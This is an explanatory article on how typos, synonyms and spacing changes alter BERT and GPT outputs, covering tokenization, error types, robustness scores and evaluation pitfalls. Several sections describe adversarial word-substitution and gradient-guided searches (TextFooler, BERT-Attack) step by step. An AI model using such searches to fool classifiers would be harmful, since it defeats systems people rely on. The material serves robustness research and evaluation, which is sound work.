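# How small text edits change the outputs of BERT-style and GPT-style language models

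## What is a small text edit, and how does a Transformer read it?

A small text edit is a change to a language model's input that a human reader either misses or reads past, such as a mistyped letter, a near-synonym or an extra space. Such edits can change the model's answer even though, for the reader, the question is the same as before. The models at issue here are Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT (Google, 2018), GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and today's chat assistants. Take the sentence "Dr Smith is a doctor." and three edited versions of it, with ␣ standing for a space:

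- Dr Smith is a doctro.
- Dr Smith is a physician.
- Dr␣␣Smith is a doctor.

Most readers would take all four to mean the same thing, but GPT-2 receives four different inputs and BERT receives only three, because BERT's preprocessing reduces the double space to a single one. A recurring question in the research is why a typo changes a model's answer to one question but not to another. Any explanation has to start with how text is converted into the model's input.

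### From letters to tokens

A Transformer operates on tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an integer that selects one row in a table of vectors, the lists of numbers on which the network computes (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, *TokSuite*, 2025). The integers are labels that don't reflect similarity in spelling. For example, "than" is 14813 and "thanks" is 27547 in GPT-2's vocabulary (*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, 2025). Any similarity between their vectors comes from training.

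GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes as standard for most language models today. The method starts from single bytes (roughly, single characters), finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, made up of 256 bytes, 50,000 tokens made by merging, and an end-of-text marker (*Neural Models for Source Code Synthesis and Completion*, 2024).

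BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, instead takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with what remains until it reaches the end. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) ran whole sentences through it, with and without typos. The table combines some of their output with examples from Altıntaş and colleagues and from *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023). Each original word is a single token, and "##" marks a piece that continues a word.

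| Original | Edited | Tokenizer | Tokens after the edit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | doctro | multilingual BERT | doc, ##tro | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| doctor | doctro | GPT-2 | doct, ro | Altıntaş and colleagues |
| nature | natuee | BERT | nat, ##ue, ##e | Kumar and colleagues |
| rather | rathee | BERT | rat, ##hee | Kumar and colleagues |
| and | abd | BERT | abd | Kumar and colleagues |
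| boat | vessel | GPT-2 | ves, sel | Berglund and van der Merwe |

The tokenizer takes the longest match at the start of "natuee", which is "nat", then splits the remaining "uee" into "##ue" and "##e". Kumar and colleagues argue that the vectors for these three pieces do not add up to anything like the vector for "nature", and that this lowers BERT's accuracy. A model also gets little practice with such pieces as separate tokens, because common letter sequences mostly occur inside larger tokens, as *BPE-Dropout* (2019) found by counting them. Longer words can break into more pieces. In an example from *From Tokens to Words* (2024), inserting one letter turns the single token "development" into "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment".

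But a typo doesn't always split a word into several tokens, and a synonym sometimes does. BERT's vocabulary contains "abd", so that typo replaces one token with another and leaves the token count unchanged. The synonym "vessel" adds a token to the sentence. When the vocabulary contains the whole synonym, the edit just selects a different row of the table.

The token count is a poor guide to the damage an edit does. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a software library of text edits from IBM Research, lists a case where replacing "of" with "off" left a question at 20 tokens but changed a model's answer from right to wrong. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", a question chosen for being easy. Each word has its own token, but 6 of their 14 models then failed the question.

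Altıntaş and colleagues came closest to isolating how much of the harm comes from the way a tokenizer splits edited words. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, alike in architecture, data sources and starting values, and gave each a different existing tokenizer. On English typos, the model with multilingual BERT's tokenizer lost 11 per cent of its clean accuracy and the model with GPT-2's lost 18 per cent. On slips to a neighbouring key, they lost 24 and 20 per cent respectively. A third model used a tokenizer that treats every byte as a token, so a typo could not break a familiar word into pieces. It still lost 17 per cent on typos, which suggests that fragmentation is not the only cause of the harm. The English test used only 40 base questions, and the figures do not describe BERT or GPT-2 themselves, because all 14 models are new decoders (a term explained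 below).

*Broken Tokens?* finds that language models still perform well when researchers split correctly spelled text into unusual tokens, such as "c" and "at" for "cat". A typo changes both the spelling and the tokens, so a fair experiment has to separate the two effects. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) separates them by comparing "youneg", which a recent tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg", with the correctly spelled "young" forced into "y" and "oung".

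The tokenizer has a much clearer effect when it erases an edit altogether. BERT's tokenizers collapse runs of spaces, so a doubled space cannot change a BERT model's answer. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps the extra space. It normally joins a single space to the word that follows, and each surplus space becomes its own token. In an example Tran chose as an illustration, doubling the spaces in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed one model's answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows. Across 1,172 questions, however, the same kind of edit lowered average accuracy by only 0.34 percentage points. Altıntaş and colleagues found that decorative Unicode letters, which look like ordinary ones in a fancy typeface, reduced their models' accuracy by 53 per cent on average. The model whose tokenizer first converts such letters to plain ones lost 11 per cent.

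### From tokens to an answer

Each token's vector, together with information about the token's position, enters a stack of layers (24 in the large version of BERT). Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. The layer computes three vectors from each token's vector, a query q, a key k and a value v. It then calculates a score for each pair of tokens i and j, qᵢ · kⱼ / √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector. It converts the scores for all j into positive weights that add up to one, and passes the weighted sum of the values vⱼ to token i. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process on the result.

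A local edit spreads because a changed token has a different key and value, which alters the sums that other tokens receive. An extra token also takes a share of the attention weights and shifts every later token by one position.

BERT is an encoder in which every token can draw on the text on both sides of it, so an edit anywhere in a sentence can alter the vector of every token in that sentence. BERT's main training task fits this design, since the model has to restore hidden tokens from the words before and after them. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, note that BERT also learned to tell whether one sentence follows another, and that RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same design, was trained without this task.

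GPT-2 is a decoder trained only to predict the next token. It computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so a typo in the fifth word leaves the vectors of the first four words unchanged. The typo can still affect the model's answer, because the answer comes after the input and is computed from all of it.

T5, a Google model from 2020, combines the two designs. Its encoder processes the whole input, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors.

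Encoders and decoders can use the same kind of tokenizer. RoBERTa is an encoder but uses the same byte-level method as GPT-2, so BERT-style models do not always use WordPiece.

Developers usually get an answer from these models in one of two ways. With an encoder, they normally add a classification layer and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The tokenizer puts a marker at the front of the input, and the classification layer turns the marker's final vector into one score per label. The label with the highest score is the answer. Moradi and Samwald fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of five tasks in broadly this way.

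With a decoder, the user more often writes a prompt, a text that sets the task, and the model continues it. For multiple-choice tests, researchers can compare the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text, without having it generate an answer. Tran's examples come from such a test, and the edits change only the question, not the answer options.

Developers usually fine-tune BERT and prompt GPT models out of habit, not because the architectures require it. They can also fine-tune GPT-2 with a classification layer, so a fine-tuned BERT and a prompted GPT model differ in more than architecture. With either method, an edit that shifts the scores doesn't change the answer if the same option still scores highest.

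### Kinds of edit

Researchers sort edits by the unit they change. A character-level edit adds, drops, swaps or replaces letters, spaces or punctuation. Moradi and Samwald give examples from a set of quiz questions: "firsdt" for "first", "discovred", "Prime Monister", "lnaguage", "heartts", the common misspelling "florescent", and "OCTOPUS" in capitals. A word-level edit changes whole words. Their examples include a dropped "was", a repeated "name name", "do a barometer measure" and the scrambled "common most color eye".

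Some of these edits change the meaning of the text. Their list includes inserting "not", a deliberate change of meaning that a good model should detect. Their synonym program also changes the meaning when it turns "precious stone" into "valued rock".

The unit also matters when studies report edit rates. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace each character, or each token, with a set probability. At a rate of 5 per cent per character, a five-letter word has a 23 per cent chance of at least one wrong letter, compared with a 5 per cent chance of any change when the rate applies per word. Two studies that both report "5 per cent noise" may therefore have damaged very different amounts of text. Chan and colleagues also separate edits that preserve the token count (replacing or shuffling tokens) from those that can change it (typos, word swaps and synonyms).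 When the count changes, the tokens of the clean and edited texts no longer line up for comparison.

Edits also differ in whether someone consults the model to choose them. A random edit, such as a simulated typing slip, is made without consulting the model. Consulting it can make edits far more harmful. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested this with BERT on film reviews. One typo in a random word lowered the score from 92.9 to 86.1. One typo in the word with the largest gradient, meaning the word to which the model's error is most sensitive, lowered it to 69.0. One typo in the word with the smallest gradient lowered the original score by barely a point.

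A searched edit is found by trying candidates on the model until its answer changes, which papers call an adversarial attack. Suppose a classifier labels "A thin plot but a superb cast" as positive. A typical word-substitution search first ranks the words by influence. It removes each word in turn, runs the model on the remaining text, and records how far the score for "positive" falls. "Superb" will probably rank first. The search then collects near-synonyms of "superb", discards those that break its similarity rules, and runs the model with each remaining candidate in place of "superb". If one changes the answer, the search stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowered the score most and moves on to the next word.

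With 50 candidates per word, a search that gets through three of these seven words runs the model more than 150 times. A successful search proves that a damaging edit exists among the candidates, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary typist would make one. Moradi and Samwald tested random edits instead. They reasoned that edits found by search represent worst cases and rarely occur in practice.

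The search above needs only the model's scores, but with access to the model's weights, a search can also use gradients to choose replacements. Chan and colleagues did this on four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. They picked positions at random, used gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens for each, and kept a replacement only if it made the text less predictable to the model. As a control, they put a random token in each position the search had changed. The searched tokens disrupted the output more than the random ones on all six models. Both versions altered the same positions, so the difference comes from the choice of token, not the amount of editing. The replacements could be any token in the vocabulary, so even a few edits can change the text's meaning.

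How well a search preserves meaning depends on its rules for replacing words. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) compares four searches that aim to preserve it. TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced, chooses from a word's 50 nearest neighbours among word vectors adjusted to reflect synonymy. It requires a similarity of at least 0.5 for the word and 0.878 for the sentence. Human raters judged its texts to be legible, grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. Another of the four takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. BERT-Attack uses BERT's ability to fill in missing words to collect 48 proposals, which can include words that fit the context but aren't synonyms. For example, it could replace "superb" with "dreadful" in a sentence about a cast, and a classifier would be right to change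 its answer.

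## When is a changed answer an error, and how is fragility scored?

Before counting a changed answer as an error, researchers have to decide whether the edit also changed the correct answer. A sentiment classifier should change its answer when "a superb cast" becomes "a dreadful cast", but not when "superb" is misspelled as "supreb".

### Two ways to be wrong

An answer-preserving edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, and an answer-altering edit changes it. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) defines a fickle error as a model changing its answer after an answer-preserving edit, and an obstinate error as a model keeping its answer after an answer-altering one. The paper's example of a fickle error comes from a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Dropping the "s" from "employers" in "employers are still driving" changed the model's answer to "neutral",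 with 94.7 per cent confidence.

Most robustness studies look only for fickle errors, so a program that answers "positive" to every film review would get a perfect score because its answer never changes. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023), drawing on earlier work, gives another reason to test edits that change the correct answer, which is that they show where the boundary between one correct answer and another lies.

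A model's accuracy can fall much further after answer-altering edits than after answer-preserving ones, though the size of the gap depends heavily on the dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts* (2023) tested language models on sentence pairs edited in both ways. In one item about a family, the answer-preserving version reads "did not have sons" and the answer-altering version reads "had a boy". With hand-written prompts on the CB dataset, accuracy fell from about 96 per cent on unedited pairs to 93.0 per cent after answer-preserving edits and 41.8 per cent after answer-altering ones. On the larger MNLI dataset, the same method's accuracy fell from about 71 per cent to 66.7 and 61.2 per cent respectively.

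Mathematics questions make obstinate errors easy to spot, because changing one number changes the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) made such changes to questions that models could answer correctly without writing out reasoning. On the English questions, one 7-billion-parameter model's answers still matched the old solution at a rate of 0.31, or 0.25 when the model had a reasoning trace to draw on. For paraphrases of the same questions, the researchers measured accuracy, because the old solution was still correct.

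Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, looked for obstinate errors in programming. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of coding exercises with automatic tests, and gave edited versions to six models of mid-2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They made up to ten cumulative edits of one kind to each problem. The edits deleted words, replaced ordinary nouns with obscure technical terms, or swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min". Whatever the edit, they ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problem. A pass after a swap of "max" for "min" therefore suggests an error, in which the model solved the original problem instead of the edited one.

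With the original function name still in the prompt, programs passed the old tests in about 85 per cent of cases under deletion, 56 per cent under jargon and 46 per cent under swaps. The paper concludes from the last figure that 54 per cent of programs reacted to the change of meaning. That estimate is probably too high, because the models failed 8 to 15 per cent of the problems before any edit, and a program that fails the old tests may also be wrong for the new problem. The 54 per cent is also an average over accumulating swaps. For most models the pass rate had dropped below 30 per cent by the tenth swap, so it must have been well above the average after the first. There is also an error in the other direction, because some edited problems may, as Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge, have remained compatible with the old tests, in which case a program was not wrong to pass them.

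The deletion result is harder to interpret. The paper refers to models that still pass after losing 90 per cent of the prompt, but its method section describes removing 10 per cent of the remaining words at each step, which leaves 35 per cent of the text after ten steps (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It also calls the high pass rate over-robustness in one place and correct tolerance in another. The inconsistency is understandable, because someone who knows the exercise could also reconstruct it from a descriptive function name, and it is unclear whether they should. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced that name with the neutral word "solved", pass rates fell by 10 to 21 percentage points across the three kinds of edit. The descriptive name therefore did much to elicit the familiar solution, whatever the rest of the prompt contained.

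One of the jargon edits changed a problem about counting runs of "non-space characters" into one about "non-space phonemes". All six models wrote the program that solves the original problem. The edited problem has no agreed solution, so these programs can't be marked right or wrong. A study needs to score edits like this separately from those that preserve or change the correct answer, or leave them out.

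### Checking that an edit keeps the answer

Many studies assume that their edits keep the correct answer. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) cites evidence that a significant portion of edited examples do not keep it, or that human raters disagree about them.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves the correct answer too, but these are separate requirements. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which they conflict: when sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

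Morris and colleagues mainly examined the quality of edits found by search. They collected edits from TextFooler, the word-substitution search described earlier, and from an older search that uses a genetic algorithm, and asked people whether the edits preserved the meaning of the passage. On a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 means "strongly agree", TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4. One of TextFooler's successful edits turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label for that review from positive to negative, which is a reasonable reading of the edited text.

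The original TextFooler study reported that raters found its edits similar in meaning. Morris and colleagues probably got a different result because they asked a different question. They point out that people may call two sentences "similar" when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning, so they asked whether the edits preserved meaning instead. They also found that a grammar checker counted more errors after the edit in half of TextFooler's texts, and that judges could tell real sentences from altered ones 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

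Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter rules for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors (or embeddings) of the old and new text to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added the grammar checker. Raters now agreed, on average, that the edits preserved meaning. On five datasets of reviews and sentence pairs, the original search had turned between 85 and 95 per cent of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones, but the stricter version did so for only 5 to 15 per cent. The word threshold had the largest effect, and removing it alone raised the success rate to between 53 and 87 per cent.

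So most of BERT's apparent fragility under this search came from edits that people would not accept. But some acceptable edits still reversed the model's judgement, such as changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd".

Even the stricter rules allow bad swaps. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements that a WordNet-based search had made in news articles. Only 20.2 per cent were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence, while 75.4 per cent were synonyms of a different sense of the word. For instance, for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which is a synonym only of the "recommend" in "the agent recommends not to travel". These counts are approximate because they come from WordNet and an automatic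 program for identifying word senses, not from human raters.

Chiang and Lee also tested the filters one by one:

- Sentence embeddings barely react to a change of meaning. Replacing words with their antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words kept it above roughly 0.80, and many searches set their threshold near 0.85 or lower.
- Word embeddings are good at excluding antonyms and poor at excluding synonyms of the wrong sense. On a measure where 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, they scored 0.98 on antonyms and 0.627 on wrong-sense synonyms.
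- The grammar checker missed most faulty verbs. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and it reported 0.97 errors per sentence.

High word-similarity thresholds also favour edits that only change a word's ending, because "films" is closer to "film" than any true synonym is. Chiang and Lee conclude that the edits from the stricter TextFooler are often just ungrammatical inflections. This is a serious objection to a claim about natural synonyms but a less serious one to a claim about fickle errors, since a reader who sees "Skip the films" still knows that the review is negative.

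A more direct check is to ask people for the answer itself instead of asking whether the meaning changed. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had annotators judge the sentiment of 100 reviews that a search had successfully attacked, before and after a synonym swap. They judged the sentiment unchanged in 85 per cent of cases when the swap was applied to the original review, and in 71 per cent when it was applied to the altered version that the search had found to be vulnerable. FLUKE, a test suite from 2025, has annotators label the edited text without seeing the original label, and drops items they find ambiguous.

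Human raters are expensive, so newer tools use a language model as the judge. Tran did this for perturber, IBM's library of text edits, using Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the original and edited texts in 313 pairs meant the same. Even a judge that approved everything would seem accurate if the edits hardly changed the text, so Tran also recorded how many characters each edit changed. The model judged that edits to formatting and padding preserved meaning every time, and that word-level edits did so in 74 per cent of cases. The average for all edits meant to preserve meaning was 67 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for a control group of edits that add hidden instructions or otherwise change the task.

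The judge evidently distinguishes the two groups, but only roughly. All 313 pairs came from six source texts. Character-level edits scored low even though Tran says a person can still recover the meaning, which suggests that the edits being tested can also distort the judge's scores. The judge may also be too lenient. It accepted one pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Tran describes these figures as a demonstration that the method works rather than a ranking of edits, which seems right.

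### People change their answers too

If rewording a question changes people's answers, a model that changes its answer may be behaving like them. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer equivalent wordings differently, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explicitly compares this with how models respond. In its test of supposedly equivalent instructions, restructuring the clauses shifted a model's annotations by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other wordings. Using synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

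In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) asked people and five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. They kept the texts fixed and varied the instructions by adding a typo to the labels, reversing the list of labels, changing the rating scale or asking the respondent to be careful. For each combination of text and instruction, they collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model, with some randomness in the models' output. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far the distribution of answers under each variant was from the distribution under the basic instruction.

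On average, people's answers diverged more than the models' did, by 0.32 against 0.22. Li and colleagues attribute the higher human figure to sampling noise, since ten answers give only a rough picture of a distribution. If 60 per cent of the population finds a text offensive, two groups of ten people with identical instructions would produce different counts, and so seem to diverge, about 82 per cent of the time. The variation in divergence between instructions is more informative than the average. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the particular change of wording affected the models much more.

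Human answers also showed a statistically significant shift in eight of 18 comparisons with the basic instruction, where chance alone would produce about one. New rating scales had the strongest effect, as expected, because a seven-point scale is a different question from a five-label one. Reversing the labels changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and a typo in the labels changed their choices of emotion. Li and colleagues still conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. Their tasks were all subjective, and they recommend repeating the test on objective ones.

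There is some evidence that models' answers are less consistent on texts that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared texts on which three human coders agreed with texts on which at least one dissented. A model's answers generally varied more across prompt wordings on the disputed texts, although the strength and even the direction of this pattern differed between models. A changed answer on a disputed text is weak evidence of a fault, but it is much stronger evidence on a school science question with one correct option, the kind used in Tran's examples.

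### Counting the damage

Every score below depends on judging whether each answer is correct. This is trivial for multiple choice. For free text, researchers often use a judge model for this too, and it has worked well in this role. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students made 10,800 judgements of model answers across a range of prompt templates, and their majority verdicts agreed strongly with the judge model's.

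On a test of N questions, a model answers C correctly in their clean form. After the edit, b of those correct answers become wrong (breaks) and r wrong answers become correct (repairs). The right-hand column gives an example with N = 1,000, C = 700, b = 50 and r = 45.

| Score | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C / N | 70.0% |
| Edited accuracy | (C − b + r) / N | 69.5% |
| Accuracy drop | (b − r) / N | 0.5 points |
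| Relative robustness | (C − b + r) / C | 0.993 |
| Break rate | b / C | 7.1% |
| Unrobustness score U | 100 × (b + r) / N | 9.5 |

The edit made one in fourteen correct answers wrong, and nearly one question in ten changed from right to wrong or back. Accuracy drop and relative robustness (edited score divided by clean score) barely reflect these changes, because the 45 answers that became correct offset most of the 50 that became wrong. Relative robustness is also misleading when a model's clean score is close to guessing, since the score then has little room to fall.

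U comes from Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*. It is the percentage of inputs whose correctness changes in either direction. Counting a repair as a fault may seem harsh, since the model ends up with the right answer. Otmakhova and colleagues reason that an answer which becomes right only after a trivial rewording still depended on the wording and not on the content. U also covers answer-altering edits, because it checks the edited input against its new correct answer. A model that adapts correctly adds nothing to U, and a model that was right before the edit and clings to its old answer adds one break. (Where a task awards partial marks, U averages the size of the change instead.)

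However, U does not capture cases where a model picks one wrong option before the edit and a different wrong option afterwards, because the answer is wrong both times. To catch these cases, a study has to count changed answers directly. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) did this alongside measuring accuracy when it tested changes as small as an added space.

Accuracy drop and U are most useful together, because breaks and repairs can be calculated from them. Half their sum gives the breaks per 100 questions, and half their difference gives the repairs. With a U of 9.5 and an accuracy drop of 0.5, there are 5.0 breaks and 4.5 repairs per 100 questions. If each of the 95 changes had been equally likely to be a break or a repair, a surplus of about ten either way would be quite ordinary. The surplus here is five, so this test can't establish whether the edit lowers accuracy,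 even though it clearly changed 95 outcomes.

Tran found this pattern with one of perturber's edits, which swaps commonly confused words, such as "their" for "there" or "off" for "of". On 1,172 science questions, the edit lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions, but it changed around fifty answers on each model. If all fifty were breaks or repairs, there would be roughly 30 breaks and 20 repairs. Average accuracy alone therefore understates how many questions the edit affects.

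### Searches and error rates

When a search chooses the edits, fragility is usually reported as the attack success rate, the share of initially correct inputs for which the search finds an edit that makes the answer wrong. Accuracy after attack is the share of all inputs that the model still answers correctly after the search. If a model starts at 70 per cent accuracy and the search succeeds on 90 per cent of its correct answers, its accuracy after attack is 7 per cent.

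A break rate for random edits and an attack success rate measure different things, even on the same model. Suppose each edit has an independent 2 per cent chance of breaking the answer, and a search can try 50 edits per input. All 50 fail with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the search succeeds on about 64 per cent of inputs. With ten edits per input, it would succeed on about 18 per cent. The break rate for random edits is 2 per cent in both cases.

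In reality the candidates aren't independent. Morris and colleagues ran two search methods under the same strict rules on film reviews. The greedy method queried BERT 27 times per review on average and succeeded on 10.6 per cent of reviews, while the genetic method used 4,432 queries and succeeded on 12.0 per cent. If each query had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, thousands of queries would change practically every answer. Some inputs seem to break easily while most withstand nearly every edit the rules allow, and an average success rate doesn't show that difference. The rate depends on the rules as well as the model. Under TextFooler's original loose rules, the same two methods had succeeded on 91 and 95 per cent of reviews.

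Some scores measure the fragility of a single input, such as the smallest number of edits that causes an error. Others, such as ρ, measure how a classifier responds to one-word changes.

With random edits, the unit of the error rate can mislead, because a rate of 5 per cent per character damages about 23 per cent of five-letter words. A sentence of ten such words then has 2.3 damaged words on average and a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one, compared with 0.5 and 40 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent per word.

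### Why clean inputs need a second run

A fine-tuned BERT classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same text. So does a test like Tran's, which compares the probabilities of fixed options. But in many studies of large decoders, the model generates its answer, and the software usually picks each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. The same unedited question can therefore get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Li and colleagues note earlier evidence that some commercial services vary even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness.

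If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, exactly one of two runs on the same text will be correct with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18 per cent when p = 0.9. An edit with no effect would therefore score a U of 18 on such questions. An edit that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.8 raises U only to 26. A researcher who ran the unedited questions only once would attribute all 26 points to the edit, although 18 of them would have appeared without it.

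Running the unedited inputs twice and computing U between the two runs gives a baseline for how much the answers change without an edit. Only the excess over that baseline can be attributed to the edit. Alternatively, a study can sample each version many times and compare the proportions, as Li and colleagues did with 100 answers per model. Ismailov and Asanova generated only one program per prompt, at a temperature of 0.7. Averaging their pass rates over thousands of programs can reduce the noise, because chance failures and chance repairs roughly cancel out. A single problem that passes at one step and fails at the next is much weaker evidence of an edit's effect.

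Searches for damaging edits are especially prone to false positives, since each candidate edit gives the model another chance to fail at random. If a model answers a question correctly on 98 per cent of runs, a search that tries up to 50 harmless edits and stops at the first wrong answer will report a damaging edit 64 per cent of the time. Rerunning both the clean text and the supposedly damaging edit several times before counting a break reduces this error and takes little compute.

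## How do small edits affect BERT-style classifiers?

A BERT classifier that labels nine in ten test items correctly may misclassify one or two of those nine after a random typo is added to each. It can misclassify seven or eight of them when a search algorithm selects the words to change and their replacements. Both figures need some correction, mostly downwards.

### Edits found by search

TextFooler, the word-substitution search described earlier, dates from 2019, when hardly anyone had tested BERT classifiers this way. Jin and colleagues ran it against the base version of BERT in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, using 1,000 test examples from each of seven datasets. In two of them, SNLI and MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The last column comes from a control experiment on three of the datasets.

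| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after search | Words changed | Accuracy when the words are picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 68.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | – |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | – |
| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 80.8% |
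| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | – |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 59.2% |
| MultiNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | – |

The search changed about three words in a short film review but nine in a news item, which barely counts as a small edit. In the control, the search changed the same share of words but picked them at random instead of starting with the most influential ones. Accuracy on the short film reviews then fell by 18 points instead of 75, so most of the drop depends on which words are changed. The control's edits were not completely random, because the search still used BERT to choose each replacement.

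An edit that fools one model often fails on another. When Jin and colleagues gave BERT the long, edited film reviews that had fooled an older convolutional network, it still classified 90 per cent of them correctly. The edits carried over better on SNLI's short sentences, where BERT got only 59 to 68 per cent right on texts that had fooled other models. An attack's success also depends on the original label. The search for edits could easily make a model label a real news article as fake, but making it label a fake article as real was much harder.

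Human judges gave the edited SNLI pairs their original label 85 per cent of the time, so some of BERT's apparent errors on that dataset were reasonable answers. Under the stricter rules of Morris and colleagues, the same search turned only 5 to 15 per cent of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones.

### Random edits

Moradi and Samwald applied 14 kinds of random edit to the test sets of five tasks, with at most one edit per text in the main experiment. The table shows BERT-large's scores for seven of these kinds of edit. The scores are accuracies, F1 scores or correlations, depending on the task, all out of 100.

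| Task | Clean | Swapped letters | Common misspelling | Deleted word | Synonyms | Reordered words | Repeated word | Wrong verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 90.4 | 76.5 | 58.4 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 74.5 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 | 78.3 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 67.5 | 76.4 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| Names in news text | 92.6 | 82.5 | 71.3 | 81.4 | 74.1 | 70.7 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| Sentence similarity | 82.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
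| Question answering | 91.6 | 81.9 | 68.6 | 78.4 | 71.5 | 76.7 | 89.6 | 88.0 |

Common misspellings lowered scores the most on three of the five tasks and were a close second on the other two. One likely reason is that the misspelling list includes words like "fluorescent", which carry the content of a question, whereas random typos often fall in words like "what". Averaged over all character-level edits, scores fell most on sentiment (17.4 points) and least on sentence similarity (9.8). Repeating a word hardly affected question classification but lowered BERT's score on finding names by 9.5 points. Capital letters lowered its score on question classification by about 12 points, but only in the version of BERT that distinguishes capitals. The other version converts all text to lower case, which removes the edit.

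A score can also drop because an edit made the text nonsensical or changed its correct label. In a study, 20 participants judged that 94 per cent of the character-level edits, repeated words and changes to verbs kept the meaning. For deletions, synonyms, negations and reordered words, only 39 per cent of the edited texts still made sense and matched the original label. Moradi and Samwald therefore had annotators relabel or discard unsuitable texts with deletions, negations or synonyms until they had 200 usable texts per dataset. They did not filter the reordered texts, so part of the drop in that column comes from texts that no longer make sense. The synonym column is stronger evidence because annotators checked those texts, though some are still odd. One edit changed "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" to "What is the diam of a golf game ball?", and RoBERTa then classified it as a request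 for a definition instead of a distance.

Results for the other three models show how training and input format affect which edits do harm. ELMo, an older network that builds each word's vector from its characters, scored 5.6 points below BERT at classifying unedited questions by type, but scored higher when a word contained an extra letter (80.4 against 77.4). XLNet, a Transformer trained to predict words in shuffled orders, lost 9 points on that task when words were reordered, while BERT lost 16. RoBERTa usually had the highest scores after an edit, but its scores on unedited text were also higher, and it lost slightly more than BERT on average.

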